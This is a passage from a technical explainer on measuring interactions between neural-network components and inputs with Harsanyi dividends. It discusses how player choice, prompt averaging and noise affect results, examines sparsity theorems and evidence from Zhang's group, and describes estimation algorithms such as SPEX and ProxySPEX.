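If a researcher always ablates components 1 and 2 of the example together, the network has only two players. The merged unit scores 2 alone, component 3 scores 0, and both together score 3. The dividends are therefore 2 for the merged unit, 0 for component 3 and 1 for the pair. They no longer show the redundancy between components 1 and 2, because no run ablates one without the other.

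Merging components 1 and 2 replaces both x₁ and x₂ in the earlier polynomial with a single variable u. Since u² = u, the polynomial (2 + x₃)(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) becomes (2 + x₃)u. In general, the new dividend of a set of units is the sum of the old dividends of all groups that have at least one member in each of those units and no members outside them. Here, the merged unit's dividend is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and its dividend with component 3 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

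Erramilli's group dividends are sums of this kind. The dividend between the three name movers and the two negative heads sums 21 dividends of individual heads, only six of which belong to pairs. The one between the name movers and the eight backups sums 1,785. Dividing a group dividend by the number of head pairs, as Erramilli does, therefore doesn't give the average dividend of a pair of heads.

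Leaving a component out of the game also changes the dividends, because that component then stays intact in every run. Without component 3 as a player, the dividend of components 1 and 2 is −3 instead of −2. The dividend of the same two heads can therefore differ between a study of three layers and a study of the whole model.

Players can also be directions in the residual stream, and researchers can divide the same computation into directions in different ways. Erramilli tested this with Tracr programs that detect whether the symbols A and B appear next to each other in that order. The compiler labels the coordinates of each program variable, so the correct description of the computation is known. Erramilli ran the programs on every possible input of the chosen length and tried to predict the detector's value from two sets of coordinates.

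The full set includes a coordinate for the detector's answer, "AB detected", so an additive model predicted the detector perfectly. When the set was restricted to the conditions behind that answer, such as "the previous symbol is A" and "the current symbol is B", an additive model explained about half of the variation. Adding products of pairs made the prediction perfect again, and the fit selected the product of those two conditions. A control program that only reports a property of the current symbol was additive in both sets.

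To check that the output uses what the product captures, Erramilli erased the detector just before the output and wrote a reconstruction in its place. The output again explained only about 55% of the variation in the correct answers with the additive reconstruction, but explained all of it when the reconstruction included the product. The edit came after all the layers, so the test doesn't show whether earlier layers could have used the reconstruction.

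The finished detector counts as a single player with a dividend of 1, while its two ingredients, counted separately, have dividends of 0 each and 1 as a pair. Both descriptions are correct. No compiler labels the coordinates of a trained network, so the claim that two parts interact always depends on how the researcher has divided the network into parts.

### The choice of prompts

Averaging over prompts can make opposite dividends cancel. Suppose a task has two equally common types of prompt. The model needs both components to score 1 on the first type, but either component alone is enough on the second.

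| Prompts | m(1) | m(2) | m(1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

On average, the components appear to contribute half a point each independently, although they aren't independent on any prompt. Berrington de González and Cox describe a similar case in medicine, in which they consider the average over both sexes meaningless. Men who drank a lot of coffee had about a third of the usual risk of Parkinson's disease in one study, but the study found no such effect in women.

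Dividends can also differ between prompts of the same form. Khemais measured interactions between layers on a handful of sentences for the name task and could not find a rule that predicts the signs of the interactions. With so few sentences, a rule may exist but be hard to find. Still, the result is a good reason to report the spread across prompts along with the average. Where the spread is wide, splitting the prompts by type may reveal two stable patterns.

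### Do dividends describe the network or the experiment?

A sceptic could conclude from these results that a dividend describes the experiment rather than the mechanism. Vaidvanathan and colleagues come close to this view, writing that the size of the interaction between a head and its bypass is determined by the evaluation conditions "and not by the circuit alone". The change in head 5.5's rank supports their claim, since the model stayed the same.

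The best reply is to vary these choices and see which results persist. The ranking of Erramilli's three pair dividends did persist, which supports a claim about which groups interact most. There is much less support for any exact value, and none for the name movers' own dividend, which changed sign.

An experimenter who has stored the logits for every subset and prompt can test the effect of rescaling the output, merging players or splitting the prompts by type without running the network again. Changing the replacement value or splitting players into smaller ones requires new runs.

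Geneticists have had a related dispute. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argued that most earlier studies had overestimated high-order interactions, in many cases because they measured every mutation against one reference protein. This lets noise and local quirks spread into many coefficients. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, replied that the old and new analyses had fitted identical functions and only the interpretation of the parameters differed. Measuring dividends from the ablated network and from the intact network can lead to the same kind of disagreement, which can be resolved with the duality formula if all the scores are known. No formula can convert results from zero ablation into results from mean ablation, because the two experiments measure different things.

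A result that changes with these choices can still be informative. Costantino and colleagues point out that the interaction for height, which vanishes on a log scale, suggests that genetic effects on height multiply. Similarly, a dividend that vanishes when the experimenter switches from probabilities to log-probabilities suggests that the components' effects on the probability of the answer multiply.

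But a stable dividend doesn't prove that two components have a special relation. Layer normalisation explained some of the growth in the search for backup heads, and it acts on every prompt and with every replacement value. It could therefore produce a stable dividend between heads that have nothing else in common.

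## Are a few dividends enough to describe a trained network?

Since n components have 2^n dividends, the full list is a useful description only if a small share of it accounts for nearly all the scores. A set function with this property is called sparse. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that trained networks are usually sparse when the players are parts of the input, such as words or image patches.

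### Evidence from input variables

In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) trained small deep neural networks (DNNs) on text, images and tables, and masked every subset of the variables in an input. For most networks, 10 to 100 dividends were enough to approximate the output on all the masked versions. They illustrate a joint effect with the sentence "sit down and take it easy", in which "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down".

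Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tested three language models on 1,000 sentences. They chose ten meaningful words in each sentence as players and measured the log-odds each model gave the next word. They left out sentences where masking all ten words lowered the log-odds by less than a set amount. They counted a dividend as salient if it was larger than 5% of the largest one for that sentence.

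| Model | Average number of salient dividends, out of 1,024 | Upper bound from their theorem |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 |

About 3% to 5% of the dividends were salient, although the number varied widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation of this number was 52, larger than the average.

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) studies three models with about 20 inputs each. One is a decision-tree model for diagnosing breast cancer, and the other two are versions of the language model BERT, one for judging sentiment and one for answering multiple-choice questions. In all three cases, a few thousand of the roughly one million dividends reproduce the scores almost perfectly. That is less than 1% of the full list, though still too many to read. Most of the important dividends have low orders.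 In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" each have a negative dividend, but their joint dividend is strongly positive.

### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues also tried to prove that such results are to be expected. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all groups S of m players. Their theorem has three conditions:

- For some M below n, every group of more than M players has a dividend of zero.
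- ū(m) never falls as m rises.
- For some positive constant p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p × ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

The third condition limits how fast the score can fall when players are missing. With p = 1, for example, the score with half the words present must average at least half the full score.

Ren, Gao and colleagues justify the first condition by arguing that a dividend for 100 words would disappear if any one of them were masked, and that such a fragile pattern is of little use in a well-trained network. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences, depending on the model. The other sentences had a larger number of salient dividends, 43 to 80 on average. For the third condition, the researchers measured values of p between about 0.9 and 1.5. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, still uses the same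 conditions.

The proof starts with A_k, the sum of all dividends of order k. A random group of m players contains any particular group of k players with probability (m choose k)/(n choose k). Averaging the inverse Möbius transform over all groups of m players therefore gives

ū(m) = Σ_{k=1}^{M} [(m choose k)/(n choose k)] A_k

Under the second and third conditions, each of these averages lies between 0 and m^p × ū(1). Writing the equation for each m from n down to n − M gives M + 1 equations for M unknown sums. Ren, Gao and colleagues show that these equations determine the sums, so bounds on the averages also bound the sums. They express each A_k as ū(1) times a sum of powers of n with leading power n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction that depends on the network.

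Large dividends with opposite signs can still add up to a small sum. The last step therefore uses η_k, which is A_k divided by the sum of the absolute values of the dividends of order k. At most |A_k|/(τ|η_k|) dividends of order k can have an absolute value of τ or more. If δ is small and the dividends don't nearly cancel, this limit grows much more slowly than the number of groups.

### What the conditions leave open

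|A_k|/|η_k| equals the sum of the absolute values, by the definition of η_k. The last step therefore holds for every set function. For example, if the absolute values add up to 10, at most 100 dividends can have absolute values of 0.1 or more. The three conditions are useful only if they keep this sum small, which they don't always do.

Suppose any one of nine components is enough for a full score of 1, and a tenth does nothing. The only group of order 10 includes the idle component, so its dividend is zero and the first condition holds with M = 9, the value Ren, Gao and colleagues used in their experiments. The average score is 0.9 with one intact component and 1 with two or more, so the second condition holds, and the third holds with p = 1. Yet 511 dividends are non-zero, each equal to 1 or −1. The theorem still holds because δ becomes large, but it no longer implies sparsity.

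Ren, Gao and colleagues list redundancy among many inputs as an exception, along with random noise, periodic outputs and parity (whether a number is odd or even). They say redundancy violates the first condition, but it does so only if M is smaller than the number of redundant players. They also trained a network to tell whether a sequence of ten digits contains an odd number of ones, and p rose to between 9.9 and 19.7.

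Another gap is that the second and third conditions concern only averages. If one pair has a dividend of 1 and another has −1, they cancel in every ū(m). A network could therefore meet the conditions and still have many dividends that cancel, so η_k has to be measured.

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) presents a newer version of the theory that replaces the three conditions with two. The average score must rise with the number of unmasked inputs, and the rise must be smooth. These conditions also concern only averages, so the amount of cancellation still has to be measured. Zhang and colleagues summed the dividends of each order, added up the absolute values of those sums, and divided by the total of the absolute values of all the individual dividends. The ratio averaged 0.38 for language models and 0.25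 for image networks, so cancellation was substantial but far from complete. The case for sparsity therefore rests more on measurements than on the theorems.

### How large a single dividend can be

Suppose a network of five components scores 1 if at least three are intact and 0 otherwise. Each trio has a dividend of 1. A group of four scores 1 but contains four trios, so its dividend is 1 − 4 = −3. For all five, the Möbius formula adds the score of the full group, subtracts those of the five groups of four and adds those of the ten trios:

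m(N) = 1 − 5 + 10 = 6

The dividends add up to 10 × 1 − 5 × 3 + 6 = 1, the score of the intact network. Leaving out the last dividend, 6, would change the predicted score to −5. Starting from the intact network doesn't help, because the damage game is the same function as the original game, as it was in the earlier example where two of three components were enough.

For scores like these, which stay between 0 and 1 and never fall when a component is added, Grabisch and Miranda proved the limit of 126 for ten components mentioned earlier, as well as limits of 6 for five components and 462 for twelve. Averaging a function over all ways of relabelling the components doesn't change the dividend of the full group, so we only need to consider functions that depend only on how many components are intact. These are weighted averages of threshold functions like the one above. If a threshold function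 on n components tolerates the loss of k of them, its n-way dividend is (−1)^k × (n − 1 choose k), so the maximum comes from the even k that makes (n − 1 choose k) largest.

With ten components, the maximum occurs when any six are enough.

| Order | Number of groups | Dividend of each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 210 | 1 |
| 7 | 120 | −6 |
| 8 | 45 | 21 |
| 9 | 10 | −56 |
| 10 | 1 | 126 |

This example shows a problem with counting salient dividends. If the threshold is 5% of the largest dividend, 126, it comes to 6.3, and none of the groups of six or seven would count as salient. That leaves 56 dividends, about as many as the average for LLaMA-7B. But these 56 add up to 511, while the intact network scores 1. A small number of salient dividends is therefore not enough to show that a short description works. One also has to rebuild the scores from the short list, as Kang and colleagues did.

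High-order dividends also amplify small errors. A ten-way dividend adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so if each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the dividend's error has a standard deviation of 0.32. Ren, Gao and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores before counting dividends. They let each score move by up to 4% of the difference between the scores for the full and fully masked inputs, and chose the adjustments that minimized the total size of the dividends. In principle, such adjustments could change a ten-way dividend by up to 41 times that difference. The researchers argue that most dividends below the threshold are really zero, because so many terms would rarely come that close to cancelling by chance. That may be right, but the adjustment favours a sparse result, and the counts in the first table use the adjusted scores.

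### Separate AND and OR terms

To describe redundancy more briefly, the group's later work combines ordinary dividends, or AND terms, with the OR terms introduced earlier. To find both kinds of term, the method in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* splits each score v(S) into ½v(S) + γ_S and ½v(S) − γ_S, then calculates AND terms from the first part and OR terms from the second. It chooses the numbers γ_S that minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the terms.

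With ten inputs, this gives 2,048 terms for 1,024 scores. Many combinations of terms fit those scores, and the method selects a compact one. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that the resulting AND terms are sparser than the original dividends.

Zhang and colleagues applied a version of this method to image networks, a network for three-dimensional shapes and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They allowed each rebuilt score to differ from the measured one by up to 2% of the average effect of masking everything. Depending on the model, an average of 10 to 79 terms per input exceeded this margin. The 100 largest terms, with an added constant, explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Larger models didn't need noticeably more terms.

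This is better evidence than a count of salient terms, because it shows that a short list reproduces the scores. A short list wouldn't normally fit a table of random numbers this well. But the list is a flexible mixture of AND and OR terms, so the fit isn't direct evidence about dividends. Zhang and colleagues also note that their objective encourages sparsity, and that AND and OR terms aren't the only way to represent what a network does.

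Researchers have similar freedom in choosing reference values, as the earlier search for baselines that leave few dividends showed. Ren, Li and colleagues also reduced the number of large dividends by adjusting the reference values, although they kept each value close to the average of its input variable.

### Large interactions and their subsets

Butler and colleagues looked for a pattern among the large interactions. They took the groups with the k largest Fourier coefficients, removed one member at a time from each group, and checked how often the smaller group's coefficient was also among the k largest. On tasks involving sentiment and image captions, it was among them more than 80% of the time. Algorithms can use this pattern to search for interactions.

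Dividends need not follow the same pattern. The torch from earlier has one non-zero dividend, for the battery and the bulb together, but it has four Fourier coefficients of equal size, for the empty set, each part and the pair. Every smaller group therefore has a non-zero coefficient, although neither part has a dividend of its own. A single dividend adds terms of equal size to the Fourier coefficients of all subgroups, so a few high-order dividends would be enough to produce the pattern that Butler and colleagues found.

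A function can also be sparse in Fourier coefficients without being sparse in dividends. Suppose a network of ten components scores 1 when an odd number are intact and 0 otherwise. This score function has two non-zero Fourier coefficients, one of them for the empty set, but all 1,023 of its dividends are non-zero, and the ten-way dividend is −512.

### Does sparsity show that a network has learned concepts?

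Zhang's group often calls salient dividends "concepts" or "symbolic" patterns. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) raise the objection that the dividends could be just a mathematical transformation of the output. They argue that real concepts should also recur across inputs and networks, and consistently favour or oppose the same answer.

In tests, a list of 30 to 100 groups usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient dividends for inputs of the same class. When two networks were trained on the same task, 50% to 95% of the salient groups in one were also salient in the other, depending on the threshold. For random sets of groups, the overlap was below 5%. This is a fairly weak control, because random groups mostly have medium orders. If the salient groups in both networks are mostly small, they will overlap more than random groups do, even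 if the networks share no specific concepts. Random groups with the same orders as the salient ones would make a fairer comparison.

Li and Zhang also trained networks on data with wrong labels or added noise. The salient groups recurred less often and were less consistent in which answer they supported. In another experiment, they coloured birds blue and backgrounds red, so a network could tell them apart by colour alone. Dividends for groups of several image patches then became relatively weak. A few dividends can easily describe such a network because it has not learned what a bird looks like. Sparsity shows that the scores have a simple description, but the network may still be relying on a crude shortcut.

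If sparsity comes from learning, it should also be weaker in untrained networks. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) reports that, before training, interactions are strongest at medium orders. Training first removes medium- and high-order interactions, then adds interactions of increasingly high order. The second phase begins when the network starts to overfit. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) treats the initial interactions as noise from the random starting weights.

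These results show that training changes the dividends, but not whether it makes them sparse. The studies add up the strength of all salient interactions of each order. Ten inputs form 252 groups of order 5 but only 10 of order 1, so these totals would also peak at the middle orders if dividends were of similar size at every order. A more direct test would compare how many dividends it takes to rebuild the scores of trained and untrained networks with the same accuracy.

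### Do the results carry over to ablated components?

The theorem of Ren, Gao and colleagues applies to any set function, including one from an ablation experiment. But their reasons for expecting its conditions to hold are about inputs. A useful image classifier must handle partly hidden objects, whereas a language model rarely has to work without half its attention heads. In the name task, ablating every head did less damage than ablating only the circuit, so restoring the other heads made the answer worse. This is a reason to check whether the *average* score falls as heads are added, though it doesn't prove that it does.

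Zhang and colleagues also distinguish their work from research on neurons and circuits. Their interactions describe how the whole network responds to parts of an input, and they don't assign them to particular components. A network could therefore have few dividends over words but many over attention heads.

Redundancy is the main reason to expect that a few dividends won't be enough. Redundant components in a real network usually each contribute something, so they don't exactly fit an OR term, which gives the full effect as soon as any one component is present. Suppose each of ten components closes half of the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1, so one gives 0.5, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875. A group of k components then has a dividend of 0.5^k, with a minus sign if k is even. All 1,023 dividends are non-zero, and 637 are larger than 5% of the largest in absolute value. Measuring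 damage from the intact network doesn't shorten the list, because the dividends are then all equal, at about 0.001. Yet the network is very simple. If the metric counts how many times the gap has halved, each component has a dividend of 1 and every larger group has 0, so the long list comes only from the scale of the output.

Existing measurements on components give only a partial answer. In the search for backup heads, using only pair dividends worked almost as well as using dividends of all orders, but Erramilli's groups of heads also had a three-way term. Butler and colleagues' pruning experiment estimated Fourier coefficients from a sample of subsets and didn't count dividends.

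Aghilar and colleagues' data on ten heads of GPT-2 small contain as many scores as there are for each sentence in the experiments with ten words. Counting how many dividends it takes to reproduce those scores in the presence game and in the damage game would test sparsity directly, at least for those ten heads.

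## How can dividends be found when there are too many subsets to test?

With ten or fifteen components, an experimenter can run the network on every subset and calculate all the dividends exactly. Applying the Möbius formula to each group separately would repeat many of the same subtractions. The fast Möbius transform avoids this by updating one table, with an entry for every subset, one component at a time:

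```
m ← a copy of v
for each component i in N:
    for each subset S that contains i:
        m(S) ← m(S) − m(S without i)
```

Half of the 2^n subsets contain any given component, so each pass takes 2^(n−1) subtractions and the whole transform takes n × 2^(n−1), or 12 in the three-component example. The cooperative game software package tucoopy calculates Harsanyi dividends this way.

| Group | Score | After component 1 | After component 2 | After component 3 |
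|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −1 |

The intermediate entries are discrete derivatives. After two passes, the trio's entry is −3, the joint effect of components 1 and 2 when component 3 is present. The last pass subtracts their joint effect without component 3, which is −2, leaving the trio's dividend of −1. With the minus sign changed to a plus sign, the same code converts dividends back into scores.

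For twenty components, the transform takes about 10.5 million subtractions, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Running the network on every subset takes much longer. Butler and colleagues needed about 1.7 seconds on an H100 graphics processor to ablate one set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measure its accuracy. At that speed, testing every subset would take half an hour for 10 heads, three weeks for 20 and 58 years for 30.

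Computing a single dividend takes far fewer runs than computing all of them. The formula for m(S) uses only the subsets of S, so a group of k components needs 2^k runs, however large the network is. A pair needs 4 runs and a group of five needs 32. It is still hard to know which groups to measure, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 487,344 trios.

### Noise grows with the order

Suppose an experimenter tests every subset on a different sample of prompts, so that each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. A dividend of order k adds or subtracts 2^k scores. Variances add up whether the scores have plus or minus signs, so the dividend's error has a variance of 2^k σ² and a standard deviation of

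2^(k/2) × σ

The standard error of a dividend is 2σ for a pair and, as in the earlier example, 32σ for a group of ten, where σ is the standard error of a single score. Since σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, measuring a ten-way dividend as precisely as a single score takes 1,024 times as many prompts per subset.

The errors can be large even at low orders. A model that answers about half of all questions correctly has a sampling error of 4.6 percentage points on a random set of 120 questions. If each subset were tested on its own 120 questions, the error would be about 9 points for a pair's dividend and 26 points for a five-way dividend.

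Testing every subset on the same prompts removes much of this error. A question that the model always answers correctly adds the same amount to every score, so its contribution cancels. Erramilli recommends pairing clean and ablated runs for the same reason. The remaining error depends on how much the dividend itself varies between prompts. With resample ablation, using the same replacement prompts for every subset also helps.

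### Fourier coefficients

When there are too many subsets to test, many methods estimate Fourier coefficients first and then convert them to dividends. The parity function of a group T is 1 if an even number of its members are intact and −1 if an odd number are. The Fourier coefficients F(T) are the weights that express the set function as a sum of parity functions:

v(S) = Σ_{T⊆N} (−1)^{|S∩T|} F(T)

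F(T) = (1/2^n) × Σ_{S⊆N} (−1)^{|S∩T|} v(S)

To convert them, let x_i again be 1 when component i is intact and 0 when it is ablated. The factor 1 − 2x_i is then −1 for an intact component and 1 for an ablated one, so a parity function is a product of such factors:

f(x) = Σ_{S⊆N} F(S) ∏_{i∈S} (1 − 2x_i)

Multiplying out the product for S gives one term for every subset T of S, with the coefficient (−2)^{|T|}. The dividends are the coefficients of f, so collecting the terms for T gives

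m(T) = (−2)^{|T|} Σ_{S⊇T} F(S)

The Banzhaf interaction index is the derivative of f with respect to all members of T, with the other variables set to one half. Differentiating removes every S that does not contain T and turns each factor for a member of T into −2. Any factor left over equals 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, so only the term S = T survives:

I_B(T) = (−2)^{|T|} F(T)

For the Shapley value, we differentiate with respect to x_i, set the other variables to t and average over t from 0 to 1. The average of (1 − 2t)^(k−1) is 1/k if k is odd and 0 if k is even, so only groups of odd size contribute:

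φ_i = −2 × Σ_{S∋i, |S| odd} F(S)/|S|

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) derives the same three conversions by rearranging sums. In the three-component example, F({1, 2}) is −0.625 and F({1, 2, 3}) is 0.125. The dividend of components 1 and 2 is therefore 4 × (−0.625 + 0.125) = −2, and their Banzhaf interaction is 4 × (−0.625) = −2.5, as before.

### Which basis suits an incomplete experiment

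Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all subsets, so they are orthogonal, and each coefficient can be estimated without knowing the others. When all 2^n scores are used, F(T) is an average, so noise causes an error of only σ/2^(n/2). Unanimity games are not orthogonal, since the game of {1, 2} is 1 whenever the game of {1, 2, 3} is.

This advantage does not automatically carry over to the dividends. To compute a dividend of order k, we add up 2^(n−k) coefficients and multiply the sum by 2^k, which brings the error back to exactly 2^(k/2) × σ. The benefit comes from keeping only the large coefficients and discarding the rest, along with their noise. Even then, an error in a retained coefficient of order 5 is 32 times as large in the dividend of the same group.

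Parity functions also describe cooperation less compactly. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single AND of d components has 2^d non-zero Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/2^d. An AND of ten components therefore becomes 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001. Parity functions are more compact for some other networks, such as the earlier one whose score depended only on whether an odd number of components was intact.

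Fitting dividends directly to random subsets can make it hard to tell some of them apart. To distinguish a dividend of {1, …, 10} from one of {1, …, 9}, the data must include a subset with the first nine components intact and the tenth ablated. If each component is intact half the time, only one subset in 1,024 qualifies. Keeping 90% of components intact raises this to about one in 26, but the two unanimity games then agree on most subsets, so their dividends are hard to separate. Erginbas and colleagues show that this conflict rules out the standard guarantees for recovering a sparse list from random measurements. Such a fit may still succeed, especially at low orders.

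### Pooled tests

We can design the subsets to narrow down which groups have dividends, instead of choosing them at random. The idea comes from group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed for detecting syphilis among soldiers. A single negative test on a mixture of many blood samples clears everyone who contributed to it.

Ablating a set H has a similar effect. It removes the dividend of every group with at least one member in H and leaves all the others:

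- v(N∖H) is the sum of the dividends of groups with no members in H.
- v(N) − v(N∖H) is the sum of the dividends of groups with at least one member in H.

If one of these sums is zero, and its dividends didn't merely cancel, there is no need to look any further at those groups.

In the 2024 paper where they also measured sparsity in three models, Kang and colleagues choose all the subsets in advance. With two test sets H₁ and H₂, four runs are enough to separate the dividends into four sums, according to whether a group has members in neither set, only H₁, only H₂ or both. More test sets give more sums. If a sum contains only one non-zero dividend, repeating the runs with extra components ablated reveals the members of its group, because the dividend disappears whenever the extra components include one of them.

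When two dividends fall into the same sum, the method sorts the dividends again with different test sets, which will probably separate the two. Once it has identified one, it subtracts that dividend from the shared sum to find the other. In simulations with 100 non-zero dividends, this procedure rebuilt functions of 1,000 inputs exactly.

For s non-zero dividends of order at most d, the number of runs grows in proportion to s × d × log n. The proof assumes that the non-zero dividends belong to randomly chosen groups. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, because words that interact strongly in pairs are likely to appear together in trios as well. Their version for noisy scores also has a theoretical guarantee. However, *SPEX*, written a year later by several of the same researchers, reports that the algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius transform amplifies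 noise.

### Splitting the groups step by step

Erginbas and colleagues remove the assumption about random groups by letting each result determine the next test. Suppose a network has eight components and no dividends above order 2. Only two groups have non-zero dividends, {7} with a dividend of 1 and {2, 5} with a dividend of 3, but the experimenter does not know this. The method first searches the groups with no members in the test set, so that it can subtract their dividends from later scores.

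| Run | Intact | Score | Minus known dividends | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 4 | 4 | All dividends add up to 4 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 1 | 1 | Groups within 5–8 account for 1, and the rest for 3 |
| 3 | 7, 8 | 1 | 1 | The groups within 5–8 don't include 5 or 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | They include 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 | {7} has a dividend of 1 |
| 6 | 3–8 | 1 | 0 | The remaining groups include 1 or 2 |
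| 7 | 2–8 | 4 | 3 | They include 2 but not 1 |
| 8 | 2, 5–8 | 4 | 3 | They don't include 3 or 4 |
| 9 | 2, 7, 8 | 1 | 0 | They include 5 or 6 |
| 10 | 2, 6–8 | 1 | 0 | {2, 5} has a dividend of 3 |

Ten runs find both dividends. Measuring every dividend up to order 2 would take 37 runs, and testing every subset would take 256.

Finding the members of one group takes on the order of d × log(n/d) tests, so finding all s dividends takes O(sd log(n/d)) runs, where the O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. For 100 dividends of order up to 3 among 144 heads, the expression gives about 1,700, compared with 497,785 runs to measure every dividend up to order 3. Erginbas and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can do much better in the worst case, since any such method needs at least sd log(n/d) / log s runs, again up to a constant factor.

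Each run depends on the results of earlier ones, so an experimenter can't do them all at once. A second version of the algorithm uses fixed test sets and groups the runs into batches. Its number of runs grows with s × d² × log n, but the number of batches doesn't depend on s.

Both versions assume that the non-zero dividends in any collection the tests can separate never add up to zero. Erginbas and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because randomly chosen real numbers almost never cancel exactly, but the dividends in a network with backup aren't chosen at random. In the three-component example, the dividends of the groups containing component 1 are 2, −2, 1 and −1, which add up to zero because ablating component 1 in the intact network does no damage. A test of component 1 alone would wrongly discard all four groups. Switching to the damage game doesn't help, because the two non-zero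 dividends of groups containing component 3 are then 1 and −1.

Backup in real networks is usually partial, so exact cancellation should be rare. However, the algorithms also require the sums for empty collections to be exactly zero. Testing every subset on the same prompts makes the scores repeatable, but a trained network still has many small dividends, whose sums will rarely be zero. Erginbas and colleagues tested their method on digital circuits and metabolic networks with exact counts. They leave open how to make it robust to noise and whether it can work without the assumption about cancellation.

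### SPEX

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, avoids amplifying noise during the search by looking for Fourier coefficients. It uses three sets of designed subsets, each of which sorts the coefficients into a table of sums. It then repeats each set with the state of certain components reversed, so that intact components become ablated and vice versa. A group's coefficient changes sign exactly when an odd number of its members are reversed.

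The pattern of signs over many such repetitions identifies the group. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, of the kind used in digital communication, to choose which components to reverse in each repetition. A decoder can then identify the group even if noise or smaller coefficients have changed some of the signs. SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from the sums and searches again until it finds no more.

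SPEX can test its subsets in parallel, but it needs many of them. For 93 to 215 players, Kang and colleagues list between 1,968 and 31,488 runs, depending on how finely SPEX sorts the coefficients. For 11 players, the finest setting needs 16,128 runs, but only 2,048 subsets exist, so an exact calculation is clearly better.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on inputs to language models by measuring how much of the variation in the scores the recovered coefficients explained on random subsets not used in the fit. For film reviews of 128 to 255 words, the coefficients explained 82%, compared with 63% for the best models without interactions. For questions about passages of 256 to 511 words, they explained 48%, compared with 44%. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the task, and even SPEX can leave about half of the variation unexplained.

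### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX replaces the designed subsets with random ones and the decoder with a standard machine-learning model. Butler and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Choose random subsets, with each component intact half the time, and measure the score of each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores. A decision tree checks components one at a time and predicts a score based on which are intact. Boosting adds many trees together, with each new tree correcting the errors of those before it.
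3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees.
4. Keep the largest coefficients, and re-estimate them by regression on the same data if this improves the predictions.
5. Convert the result to dividends, Shapley values or another index.

The third step computes each tree's Fourier coefficients, working upwards from the ends of the tree, where the prediction is a constant. Suppose component i splits the data into an ablated branch and an intact branch, whose coefficients for a set of components T are A(T) and B(T). The combined tree then has the coefficient (A(T) + B(T))/2 for T, and (A(T) − B(T))/2 for T with i added.

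For the torch, a tree can check for the battery first and, if it is present, check for the bulb. The branch with a battery predicts 1 if the bulb is present and 0 if it is not, so its coefficients are ½ for the empty set and −½ for the bulb. The branch without a battery always predicts 0. Combining the two branches gives coefficients of ¼ for the empty set, −¼ for each part and ¼ for the pair. The pair's dividend is therefore (−2)² × ¼ = 1, which is correct.

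Trees find interactions efficiently when large groups with large coefficients have subgroups whose coefficients are also large, a pattern Butler and colleagues observed for inputs. ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n subsets for n players, or about 2,100 to 8,300 for 144 players. The 5,000 runs for their pruning experiment on 96 heads took about two and a half hours on one processor. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), an outside appraisal, finds the SPEX approach easy to transfer to other models but notes that its developers tested it on only a few datasets.

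ProxySPEX works less well when a group of components has a large coefficient but its subgroups don't. Each split in a tree usually has to improve the prediction immediately. If the score depends only on whether an odd number of five components are intact, splitting on any one of them doesn't improve the prediction, so nothing favors choosing it for a split. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on artificial functions that had coefficients for ten random groups of five but none for their subgroups.

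A high-order dividend doesn't cause this particular problem, because an AND has nonzero Fourier coefficients for all its subgroups. But random subsets rarely include every member of a large group. Only about five of 5,000 subsets would include ten given components, too few to estimate their joint dividend reliably.

The last step carries another risk because the conversion is exact for the fitted trees but not necessarily for the network. A dividend describes the network with almost everything ablated, but random subsets of 96 heads almost always leave between 30 and 66 intact, so the dividends come from extrapolating far beyond the data. Damage dividends require a similar extrapolation towards the intact network. Banzhaf interactions are safer to report from such data because they average over the kinds of subsets that the experiment tested.

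### Newer methods and software

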